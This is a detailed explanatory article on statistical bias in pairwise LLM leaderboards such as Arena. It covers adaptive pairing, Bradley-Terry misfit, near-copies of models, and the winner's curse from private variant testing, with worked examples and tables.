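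Nie and colleagues analyze a case with two options and three rounds. Each option gets one trial, and the one with the better result gets the third trial, with ties going to the first option. If both have a true success rate of 50%, the expected value of each option's observed average is 43.75%. The better option does not always have the smaller bias. The bias is larger for the first option when both success rates are close to 100%, and larger for the second when both are close to zero.

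Their simulations also show why an experimenter must keep trying every option. Under a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average so far, the bias of the best option levelled off but never disappeared, because after an unlucky start that option might never be tried again. Under a rule that gives extra weight to options with few trials, the bias of the best option soon shrank towards zero.

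Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, because it covers only a fixed option after a fixed number of rounds. They give an exact formula for the bias of an option's average when it has received N trials:

bias = − Cov(average, N) / E[N]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when higher averages tend to come with more trials. In the two-vote example, it is 0.1875 and the expected number of votes is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125 and the expected win rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the model got its second vote only after losing the first, the covariance would be negative and the expected win rate would be 62.5%.

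The formula also covers experiments that stop early. Shin and colleagues give the example of collecting results until the first success. Under this rule, a model with a true win rate of 50% has an expected recorded rate of 69%. Choosing the option with the best average after the experiment also biases that option's average upwards. So the averages from an adaptive experiment can be too low for most options and still too high for the one chosen as the winner.

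On a leaderboard, the bias from pairing is much smaller than in these examples. Suppose a model gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, so its true win rate is 50%, and gets another 1,000 only if it won at least half of the first batch. Its rating will be about 2 points too low on average, while the standard error after 1,000 votes is 11 points. With batches of 100 votes the bias would be about 7 points, and with batches of 10,000 it would be less than 1 point.

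### Adaptive pairing in schools

The theorems of Nie and Shin concern simple averages. Adaptive pairing has another effect in a Bradley-Terry fit, one that educational researchers argued over for years. In comparative judgement, a way of marking essays and coursework, judges see two pieces of work at a time and say which is better, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their decisions into scores. Alastair Pollitt, formerly of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, developed an adaptive version in which a computer uses earlier judgements to pair work of similar quality.

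In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) describes the first large trial. Twenty-eight judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools, making about 120 comparisons each. The first four rounds followed the Swiss system. After that, the software looked for pairs in which the better portfolio had estimated odds of about 2 to 1. The judges saw less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. School examiners rarely achieve such reliability with ordinary marking.

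The statistic behind these figures is called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

Scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a typical error of 0.8 have a reliability of 0.72. If something stretches their standard deviation to 3 while the calculated error stays at 0.8, the reliability rises to 0.93, even though we know no more about the essays.

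Adaptive pairing can stretch the scores even if judges toss a coin every time. Each essay's number of wins then depends only on luck and varies just as much as under random pairing. Under random pairing, an essay with 12 wins out of 20 has been paired with average opponents and scores about 70 points above the mean on Arena's scale. Under adaptive pairing, lucky essays are paired with each other. If the essay's opponents average 150 points above the mean, the same 12 wins put it at about 220, because the fit adjusts for the opponents' scores even though those are also due to luck. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from completely random data.

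Pollitt replied that the simulations did not represent real assessments. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment and Sylvia Vitello then ran an experiment with 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, a later study of the same essays, describes them as diary entries or blog posts of around 500 words. In the adaptive part, 18 examiners compared pairs of essays, and each essay appeared about 14 times. A separate group of 16 examiners judged randomly chosen pairs of the same essays, and each essay appeared about 13 times. The examiners from the adaptive part also compared 20 of the essays in a near-complete round robin, which showed how far apart those essays really were.

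The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after Bramley and Vitello used the round robin to remove the stretching. The random study had a reliability of 0.72. Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, although the two studies had different judges and the adaptive one had slightly more judgements per essay. But the scores from the random study agreed slightly better with other measures of the pupils' work, so the higher reliability did not make the adaptive scores more valid.

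Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data and argue that the fitting method causes much of the problem. With so few judgements, some essays win or lose every comparison and have no finite score. Software therefore adds a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle, much as fictitious games do for an unbeaten hockey team. The table gives the standard deviation of the essay scores in logits, the natural-logarithm version of the scale. One logit is about 174 points.

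| Fitting method | Adaptive study | Random study | All judgements combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | no finite result | 1.52 |
| Common default penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Small share of a win each way for every pair | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same with a larger share | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the essays' scores were about three times as spread out in the adaptive study as when all the judgements were combined. The common default penalty, which depends on each essay's share of wins, hardly helped. Adding a fraction of a win in each direction between every possible pair worked much better, because it links essays that the adaptive rule did not pair. The larger fraction worked well for the adaptive data but shrank the random study's scores too much, so the right penalty depends on how adaptive the pairing was.

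Hamilton and Tawn found the same pattern in simulations of 100 items judged 20 times each. With random pairing, all four penalties they tested kept the bias small. With Swiss pairing, strong items were rated too high and weak items too low, and only the penalty that adds wins for every pair largely prevented this. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated data and subtracts it. This removed most of the bias in their simulations, but they could not apply it to the real essays because they did not have the details of the pairing algorithm. The pairing rule can be ignored when fitting the model, but this correction for small-sample bias requires it.

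The company behind the adaptive software eventually accepted that there was a problem. Kimbell, who led the original work on the method at Goldsmiths, University of London, reports that the company had compared two panels judging the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability statistic was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies, the correlations were higher, at 0.86 and 0.87, with a reliability of about 0.9. Two of the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated assessments of 100 items over 40 rounds. They found that the statistic was too high in the early rounds, especially when the judges were inconsistent. In the simulations with expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about 10 rounds sooner than random pairing.

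Their solution was to stop the software from pairing items that were too close. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5 logits, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, with at least 15 rounds of judging. At that gap, a judgement carries about 60% as much information as one between equal items, compared with 90% under the original setting of 2 to 1. Bramley told Kimbell that the solution was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile when random pairing gives a secure result with a few more rounds. Kimbell chose to reduce adaptivity rather than remove it. RM, which now sells the software, maintains in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that its results are efficient and reliable. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped work on its own adaptive scheme because of the concerns about reliability.

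The essays in these studies received about 14 judgements each, while a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter Arena's public list. Lucky streaks matter far less at that scale, so the stretching should be small for established models. It is a greater concern for new models, small category leaderboards, and private evaluations with a few dozen judgements per model.

### Arena's active sampling rule

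Arena's founding paper proposes a formal rule for choosing the next pair, which LMSYS calls active sampling. The probability of showing pair a is proportional to

√( Σₐ / nₐ ) − √( Σₐ / (nₐ + 1) )

Here nₐ is the number of votes that pair a has received so far, and Σₐ is the estimated variance of the pair's results after dividing each vote by the platform's probability of showing that pair. The first square root is proportional to the width of the confidence interval for the pair's win rate, and the second is proportional to the expected width after one more vote. The platform therefore most often shows the pairs whose intervals it expects another vote to narrow most.

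A pair's chance of being chosen depends most on how many votes it already has. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. The rule uses only recorded votes, so the comparisons it leaves out are missing at random. It also gives a model few extra votes for winning, which keeps the covariance in Shin's bias formula small. A greedy rule that kept showing the current leaders would make that covariance much larger.

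LMSYS tested the rule by simulation. It fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, then generated artificial votes from those scores, choosing pairs either at random or with the rule.

| Goal | Votes with random pairing | Votes with active sampling | Extra votes for random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of all pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Bradley-Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

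The rule is designed to estimate win rates for individual pairs precisely, and it saves many votes on that task. But for the scores that determine the ranking, random pairing needed only 5% more votes. A precision of 0.3 on this test's scale corresponds to about 52 points, so the simulation covers only the early stage of a leaderboard. Bramley's question about essays also applies here, because 5% is a small saving for a pairing rule that is harder to explain and audit. Researchers who audited Arena in 2025 said they saw no sign that the platform used the rule.

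Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimate how much each possible matchup would reduce uncertainty about a chosen model's score. They report that choosing matchups by this estimate reduces uncertainty more effectively than Arena-style active sampling.

In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) chose both the pairs and the prompts adaptively, and obtained accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. A sorting algorithm decides which two models to compare, and users then judge their answers until one model has a clear lead. Stopping then would normally exaggerate the evidence, as in the example of stopping at the first success. The method avoids this by keeping a running total for each model, which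 starts at 1 and grows when votes favour that model. The worse model's total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the comparison runs. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as either total reaches 20 and keep the risk of naming the wrong winner at 5% or less. The guarantee covers which model is better but not by how much, so it suits a ranking better than a table of scores.

It also does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, because each test concerns only the two models being compared. LMSYS's simulation, by contrast, drew all its artificial votes from that formula, so it shows how many votes active sampling saves when the formula is correct, but not what happens to the scores when real preferences depart from it.

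## Why the mix of opponents changes scores when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit

The argument for ignoring the pairing rule assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is right. When it is wrong, no set of scores can match the win rates of every pair, and pairs with more votes have more influence on the fit. The scores therefore depend on how often each pair is matched, and collecting more votes does not remove this dependence.

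### What the fit converges to

The fitted scores make each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Divide both sides of that equation by the model's number of votes, and let the votes grow without limit. The share of votes that i wins against j then settles at its true value, πᵢⱼ, and the equation becomes

Σⱼ qᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ is the share of model i's votes that come from matches with j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability from the formula. If the formula is right, πᵢⱼ equals pᵢⱼ for every opponent and the shares do not matter. If it is wrong, it predicts too many wins against some opponents and too few against others, and the fit can only make these errors cancel in an average weighted by the shares. A different mix of opponents changes the weights, so the errors no longer cancel and the scores must change.

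Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, solves the equation approximately for contests that are not too lopsided. On Arena's scale, the solution is

sᵢ ≈ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ (sⱼ + dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the gap in points that the results between i and j would imply on their own. Each opponent thus implies a score for model i, and the fit averages these scores in proportion to the votes.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, platforms that pair models adaptively can get different rankings of the same models from the same users if they use different pairing rules, even with unlimited votes.

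### One model, three scores

Suppose that models P and Q both have 1200 points, held in place by thousands of votes against other models. Model X beats P in 70% of votes and Q in 50%, while model Y beats each of them in 60%. X's results against P imply a score of 1347 and its results against Q imply 1200, so its published score depends on how often it meets each of them. Y's score is about 1270 whichever of the two it meets more often.

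| Share of X's votes against P | X's overall win rate | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 1331 | 1270 |
| 50% | 60% | 1270 | 1270 |
| 10% | 52% | 1214 | 1270 |

X leads Y by 61 points under the first schedule and trails by 56 under the last, although users' preferences are the same in both. Collecting more votes would only narrow the uncertainty around X's score, which is 1331 under the first schedule and 1214 under the last.

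Each number correctly measures how X does against a particular mix of opponents. Sargent and colleagues use a target ranking in which every pair counts equally, and X and Y tie under it. When some pairs meet more often than others, weighting the votes can make the fit estimate this target ranking.

### Where the misfit comes from

Bradley-Terry can fail to fit because users want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In every pair, the alphabetically earlier model wins 60% of votes. Although every user is consistent, Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce these results. If a beats b and b beats c with 60% of votes each, it predicts that a beats c with 69% rather than 60%.

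In this population, the schedule changes how far apart the scores are. If the platform pairs only neighbours, each model scores 70 points above the next and a finishes 352 points above f, which predicts that a would win 88% of their votes. Votes between a and f alone would give a gap of 70 points, and a full round robin gives about 120. The order is always the same, but a platform that mostly pairs models of similar strength would exaggerate the distance between the top and the bottom.

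Arena's users disagree systematically. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons covering 52 models and 116 languages. When they fitted separate rankings for each language family, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. One of them, Grok-4, came last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages. Part of this movement may be noise, since they fitted some rankings to as few as 50 votes.

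Another cause, Xing suggests, is that voters notice some differences more easily than others. A broken answer is obvious, while a subtle factual error takes effort to find. A large difference in quality can therefore produce a nearly even vote in one pair and a one-sided vote in another.

The formula's curve may also have the wrong shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the results, requiring only that a larger gap in strength never lowers the favourite's chances. Yamasaki reports that this can improve predictions and rankings in football, baseball and tennis, but did not test it on Arena's votes.

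The most severe misfit is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go. Version A of the program AlphaGo beat version B in 70% of games, version B beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat version A in 60%. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists a similar violation in early Arena votes, involving the small open models RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. But the same data contained a model that beat every other model head to head. A single triple is weak evidence, because some cycles will appear by chance when there are many triples and few votes per pair.

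### Testing the formula on eight datasets

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the formula on results from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, Renju, StarCraft, Hearthstone and Arena. The Arena data contained about 1.5 million votes on 129 models.

Researchers used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the Bradley-Terry formula fits. They split each dataset at random into two halves and used the first half to compute two extra quantities for each match, such as the two players' ratings in that half. They then fitted the second half twice, once with the formula alone and once with the extra quantities added. If the formula is right, the additions can improve the fit only by luck, and statistical theory predicts how much improvement to expect from luck.

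The test rejected the formula for all eight datasets. For Arena the p-value was about 0.001, so votes generated by the formula would show an improvement this large about once in a thousand tries. A version of the test that used the players' earlier ratings had not rejected the formula for Arena, so Tang, Wang and Jin used quantities designed to detect cycles instead. Trying two versions weakens the evidence slightly, but it is still strong if the p-value is doubled to account for this.

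Another version of the test allows for adaptive pairing by using each model's running Elo rating just before the vote. It rejected the formula for Arena with a p-value below one in ten billion. Running ratings also reflect changes in users or prompts over time, so this result does not show that the formula would fail within a single month.

Arena's schedule was also uneven. The correlation between the ratings of the two models in a match was 0.37, close to the 0.40 for online chess, so strong models tended to meet other strong models. These data therefore met both conditions for a schedule effect.

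### When pairing reverses a clear order

Under one kind of schedule, misfit does little harm to the order. Tang, Wang and Jin prove that if every model meets the same mix of opponents, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by win rate. Replace qᵢⱼ in the score equation with qⱼ, a share that is the same for every model i:

win rate of i = Σⱼ qⱼ pᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is now the same increasing function of sᵢ for every model, so a model with a higher win rate must have a higher score, whether or not the formula fits.

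Ranking by win rate can still contradict head-to-head results. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C with about 60% of votes, while B beats C with about 88%. With equal votes in each pair, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 20 points ahead. If half the votes were between A and B and a quarter were in each of the other pairs, A would lead by about 17 points.

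When models meet different opponents, the Bradley-Terry fit can rank one model above another that does at least as well against every opponent. Tang, Wang and Jin constructed an example with five players, numbered so that each does at least as well as the next against every opponent. The table shows how often the player in each row beats the player in each column. The last column gives the fitted scores when only four pairs meet (1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5), all equally often.

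| Player | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 952 |
| 2 | 1% | – | 60% | 70% | 99% | 154 |
| 3 | 1% | 40% | – | 60% | 99% | 798 |
| 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | – | 51% | 7 |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | – | 0 |

Player 3 meets only player 5 and wins 99% of those games, which puts it 798 points above player 5. Player 2 would win just as often against player 5 but never meets them. The model compares the two through player 4, who barely beats player 5, so player 2 is rated only 154 points above player 5. The scores predict that player 3 would beat player 2 in 98% of games, but the true figure is 40%.

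Confidence intervals do not reveal the problem. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the interval ran from 125 to 203 points for player 2 and from 726 to 813 for player 3. Checking the fit would not reveal it either, because the scores reproduce the results of all four pairs perfectly. The four pairs form a chain with no loops, and misfit is detectable only when two routes through the comparison graph imply different score gaps between the same players. Arena's graph has many loops, so such a large reversal is unlikely there.

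### Why Elo still predicts well

Tang, Wang and Jin also compared how well different rating systems predict the next result: Elo, a version of Elo that gives each player several numbers so that it can represent cycles, and a plain record of the win rate in each pair. They used log loss, which is lower when a method gives higher probabilities to the results that occur. A method that always predicts a 50% chance of winning has a log loss of 0.693.

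| Data | Results per competitor | Elo | Several numbers per player | Win rate of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo beat both alternatives on Arena's votes, even though the test had rejected Elo's formula on the same data. This can happen because a method's loss has two parts, the misfit that remains with the best possible settings and the added loss from learning those settings from limited data. For Arena, Elo has to learn 129 numbers, while the record of pairs has to learn 8,256 win rates. In Renju and tennis, where each player has only about 50 results, the added loss from learning outweighs any gain from a more flexible method.

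Arena has plenty of votes per model, so this disadvantage is small and a flexible method should benefit from any substantial misfit. The flexible method does benefit in Hearthstone, a card game in which the competitors are types of deck. On Arena's votes, its best possible fit is hardly better than Elo's. The misfit is detectable with 1.5 million votes but too small to be useful in prediction.

A rating method can also predict well and still produce a wrong ranking. Log loss measures predictions only for pairs that meet, and the ratings are fitted to those same pairs. In the five-player example, Elo would predict the four scheduled pairings as well as any method could, but it would be wrong about players 2 and 3, who never meet.

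### The effect of near-copies

The mix of opponents also changes when the list of models changes, which can change a model's score even if the model stays the same and its developer does nothing. In the example of X and Y, if the platform picks opponents evenly from the list, X faces P and Q equally often and has the same score as Y. If the developer of P then adds eight versions of P that behave like the original, nine of X's ten opponents are versions of P, and X's score rises from 1270 to 1331. Adding eight versions of Q instead would lower it to 1214.

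Extra versions of a model would not bias X's score if the Bradley-Terry formula held, because each would imply the same score for X as every other opponent. When the formula does not fit, the extra versions give more weight to X's results against that one family. Weighting every pair equally does not fix this, because a family of nine versions then counts nine times.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a simple example. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have the same score. Adding an exact copy of C changes the scores, because B usually beats both C and its copy, while A usually loses to both. In a full round robin, the Bradley-Terry fit then puts B about 90 points above C and its copy, and A about 90 points below them. A therefore scores about 180 points lower than B, even though A beats B 99% of the time.

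In their remedy, Nash averaging, two imaginary players each choose a mix of models. Each player's payoff is the average log-odds that a model from their mix beats one from the other player's mix. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread mix. A model's rating is its average log-odds of beating the models in that mix. In the example, A, B and C each get a third of the weight. When a copy of C is added, C and its copy get a sixth each, and every rating stays at zero.

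This protection against copies can leave ratings dependent on very few votes. If one model beats all the others more often than not, the equilibrium consists of that model alone, and the ratings depend only on results against it. The model at the top of Arena's list in November 2026 had 4,273 votes spread over many opponents, so most other models would be rated on a handful of votes or none. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a similar objection for sets of tasks, where the method may assess agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data.

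A tiny change in the win probabilities can also move the equilibrium a lot. In another three-model example from Balduzzi and colleagues, such a change lowers one model's rating by 1.5 in log-odds, or about 260 points. Ratings this sensitive would be hard to use with noisy votes.

Later work extends the idea to language models. Each comparison involves two models and a prompt, so the game needs at least three players. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), an earlier extension to more players did not guarantee protection against copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) restores this protection by selecting the equilibrium using a measure of spread that counts identical options as one.

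They rated 17 models on 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge instead of human voters. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 extra prompts, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the new method even after 500. The method's guarantee covers only exact copies, although its rankings degraded gradually with near-copies. The method also needs a judgement on every pair of models for every prompt, which public voting does not provide.

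### How large the effect is on a real leaderboard

The best estimate of the misfit comes from Xing, who analysed 57,477 Arena votes. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of 32 models. Inconsistencies around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for programming prompts, but there were too few votes in that category to be sure.

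After allowing for chance, the Bradley-Terry formula lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. By Xing's approximation, which relates this loss to the size of the errors, the results of a typical pair differ from the fitted gap by about 15 points, the difference between winning 50% and 52% of votes. The misfit would be smaller on Arena's main leaderboard, which counts ties as half-wins. When Xing counted ties this way, the evidence for any misfit fell just short of statistical significance.

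In the example of X, P and Q, the implied scores differed by 147 points. Suppose instead that X does 15 points better than its score predicts against P and 15 points worse against Q. Cutting matchups with P from 90% of X's votes to 10% then changes X's score by 24 points instead of 117. Real models also have far more than two opponents. If a model meets 20 opponents equally often and errors of this size are unrelated across opponents, they largely cancel and leave a shift of about 3 points.

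Near-copies have even less effect at this scale. If X does 15 points better than expected against one family of models, and new versions raise that family's share of X's votes from 5% to 15%, X gains about 1.5 points. The experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the effect is small under ordinary conditions. Before they added any copies, their ranking differed from the Elo ranking only in placing a few models one or two places higher or lower.

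A shift of 3 points can still matter near the top, where the first 23 models in Arena's November snapshot were within about 41 points. The shift is as large as the published margin of error for a model with 84,000 votes, and that margin does not account for it. For most other models, sampling error is a bigger problem. Sargent and colleagues found that the top model's rank set on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1 to 29.

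Xing's estimate covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show often, 74 of the 496 possible among those 32 models. Misfit could be larger in the other pairs, and we could not detect it from these votes. The effect could also be larger for a model with few opponents or an unusual style, because a few pairs then determine its score and their errors are less likely to cancel.

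## Testing many private variants and publishing the best

Near-copies of a model hardly change other models' scores. A company can gain much more from near-copies of its own model by testing them privately and publishing only the one that scored best.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models in ordinary votes under code names such as "gremlin" or "frost". A company learns how its variants scored, releases one and drops the rest. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the platform publishes results only for publicly available models, so the rejected variants' scores never appear on the leaderboard.

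Companies have good reasons to test this way. Developers of a language model usually end up with several candidates whose final training differed slightly. One may be better at programming and another at conversation, so the company has to choose between them. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out in April 2025 that users also enjoy trying new models before anyone else. But when a company picks the variant with the highest score, it is selecting partly for luck.

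### What the audit found

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) had no access to Arena's internal records, so they counted private variants by running a script on the public site from January to March 2025. The script collected 5,864 comparisons, about 150 a day. In nearly all of them, it asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

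When a code-named model named its maker, Singh and colleagues counted it as that company's variant.

| Company | Private variants on the main leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Meta | 27 |
| Google | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 |
| OpenAI, Nvidia | 2 each |
| xAI, Alibaba, Reka, StepFun | 1 each |

Meta ran its tests shortly before it released Llama 4. A smaller sample from Arena's leaderboard for models that read images included 16 more Meta variants, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with an abstract that no longer names Meta but adds that the company with 27 variants made one of them public, in second place on the leaderboard.

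Asking models who made them is an imperfect method. Several code-named models answered that they were ChatGPT, but they belonged to LMArena, which was testing a system that passes prompts to other companies' models. Nvidia's two variants described themselves as built on Meta's Llama, so another company's Llama-based model could have been counted as Meta's. The count could also be too low, because fourteen code-named models never revealed a maker. One of these was "anonymous-engine-1", and the similarly named "anonymous-engine-2" identified itself as Meta's. LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27.

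Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were testing private variants before the period their sample covers. A Google model took first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024. An OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. They argue that no company can develop a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. This evidence is indirect, since a company could also release successive versions of a model that it is still training.

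The lead authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. While submitting one of them in late 2024, they noticed that it appeared in fewer votes than models from larger companies. They asked the organisers in November and learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. Singh and colleagues give this experience as a reason for the study in their NeurIPS slides, and the paper also discloses it. Cohere's variants in the table were part of the study's experiments. Cohere would benefit from rules that held back its larger rivals, but readers can check most of the argument about scores with a short calculation.

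### Picking the luckiest of several identical variants

Suppose a company submits N copies of the same model. Each copy's measured score is the true score plus an error that comes from the luck of the votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is 347/√3000, or about 6.3 points. The error of any one copy is zero on average, but the highest of several errors is usually positive:

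expected error of the best copy = σ × d(N)

Here σ is the standard error of one copy's score, and d(N) is the average of the highest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then the highest draw falls below x with probability Φ(x)^N, because all N draws must fall below x.

| Identical copies tested | d(N) | Average error of the best, 3,000 votes each | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true score |
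|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 28% |

The error grows slowly with the number of copies, increasing by fewer than 5 points between 10 copies and 50. Selection has a larger effect on the published 95% confidence interval. With 27 copies, the interval for the highest-scoring one contains its true score only if none of the 27 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each score has a 97.5% chance of meeting that condition, so the interval has about a 50% chance (0.975 to the 27th power) of containing the true score.

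This error is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which nobody knows what the item is worth and the bidder who overestimates its value most tends to win. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) that researchers in genetics and clinical trials have studied the same problem, while language model evaluators have mostly neglected it.

Testing even a single variant can inflate published scores if the company publishes only good results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out an example for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that seem to help, and it also applies to leaderboards. Suppose a new variant is truly 6.3 points worse than the company's current model, whose score is known exactly, and the standard error of the variant's score is also 6.3 points. The variant will look better than the current model about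 16% of the time. If the company releases it only in those cases, its published score will be about 10 points too high on average.

LMArena replied to the audit's calculations in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, which relates the bias to the number of variants M and the number of votes n for each. The appendix to the audit derives such a relation by replacing d(N) with the approximation √(2 ln N):

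bias ≈ 347 × √(2 ln M / n) = 491 × √(ln M / n)

The number of votes belongs under the square root, as in the standard error. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the formula gives 17.7 points, as Singh and colleagues report. But the formula is an approximation, and for 50 variants its result is about a quarter too high. The exact value is 14.3 points.

LMArena's simulation, which started from real Arena votes, gave about 11 points for the same case. Ties reduce the standard error and may explain part of the remaining difference. If 23% of votes were ties, as for the leading model in November 2026, 14.3 points would fall to about 12.5, so the two sides nearly agree about identical variants. Even 11 points is more than the leading model's 7-point margin over the runner-up in November 2026, though LMArena called the effect negligible.

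### When the variants really differ

Companies rarely test identical copies. Their variants differ in quality, so choosing the best score also tends to choose a better model. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. Measured scores then vary for two reasons, with a total standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best one lies on average

d(N) × √(τ² + σ²)

points above the average variant. The real share of this lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the rest is the winner's curse. The table gives the split for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

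| Spread of true scores (τ) | Best measured score above average | Real | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, a company gains more from testing them, and the published score has less error because luck is less likely to decide which variant comes first. With a spread of 20 points, the best of 27 variants scores 42 points above average, and about 38 of those points reflect real ability.

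*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same split and connects it to the breeder's equation from agriculture. When a farmer sows seed from the tallest plants, the next generation is taller than average but shorter than the chosen plants, because some of them owed their height to good soil. The share of the height advantage that carries over corresponds to the real share in that split.

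The audit does not separate the two parts. Its proof shows that the best of several measured scores is higher on average than a typical one, but not by how much the best score exceeds the true strength of the model that earned it. When variants differ, the audit's appendix calls the whole lead "bias" and concludes that the bias would persist even with unlimited votes. LMArena's note correctly objects that the lead remaining with unlimited votes would be the chosen model's real advantage over the average of the variants the company tested.

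The appendix uses an approximation to calculate that the best of 50 variants with a spread of 20 points leads by 56 points. Without the approximation, the lead is about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are error.

### What fresh votes do

The winner's curse affects only the votes that the company used to choose a variant. Votes collected afterwards are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so they pull the score back towards the truth. If the published score pools n old votes and m fresh ones with equal weight, the remaining error is

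error after m fresh votes = original error × n / (n + m)

An equal number of fresh votes therefore halves the error. For the best of 27 identical variants, 3,000 fresh votes reduce it from about 13 points to 6, and 27,000 reduce it to a little over 1.

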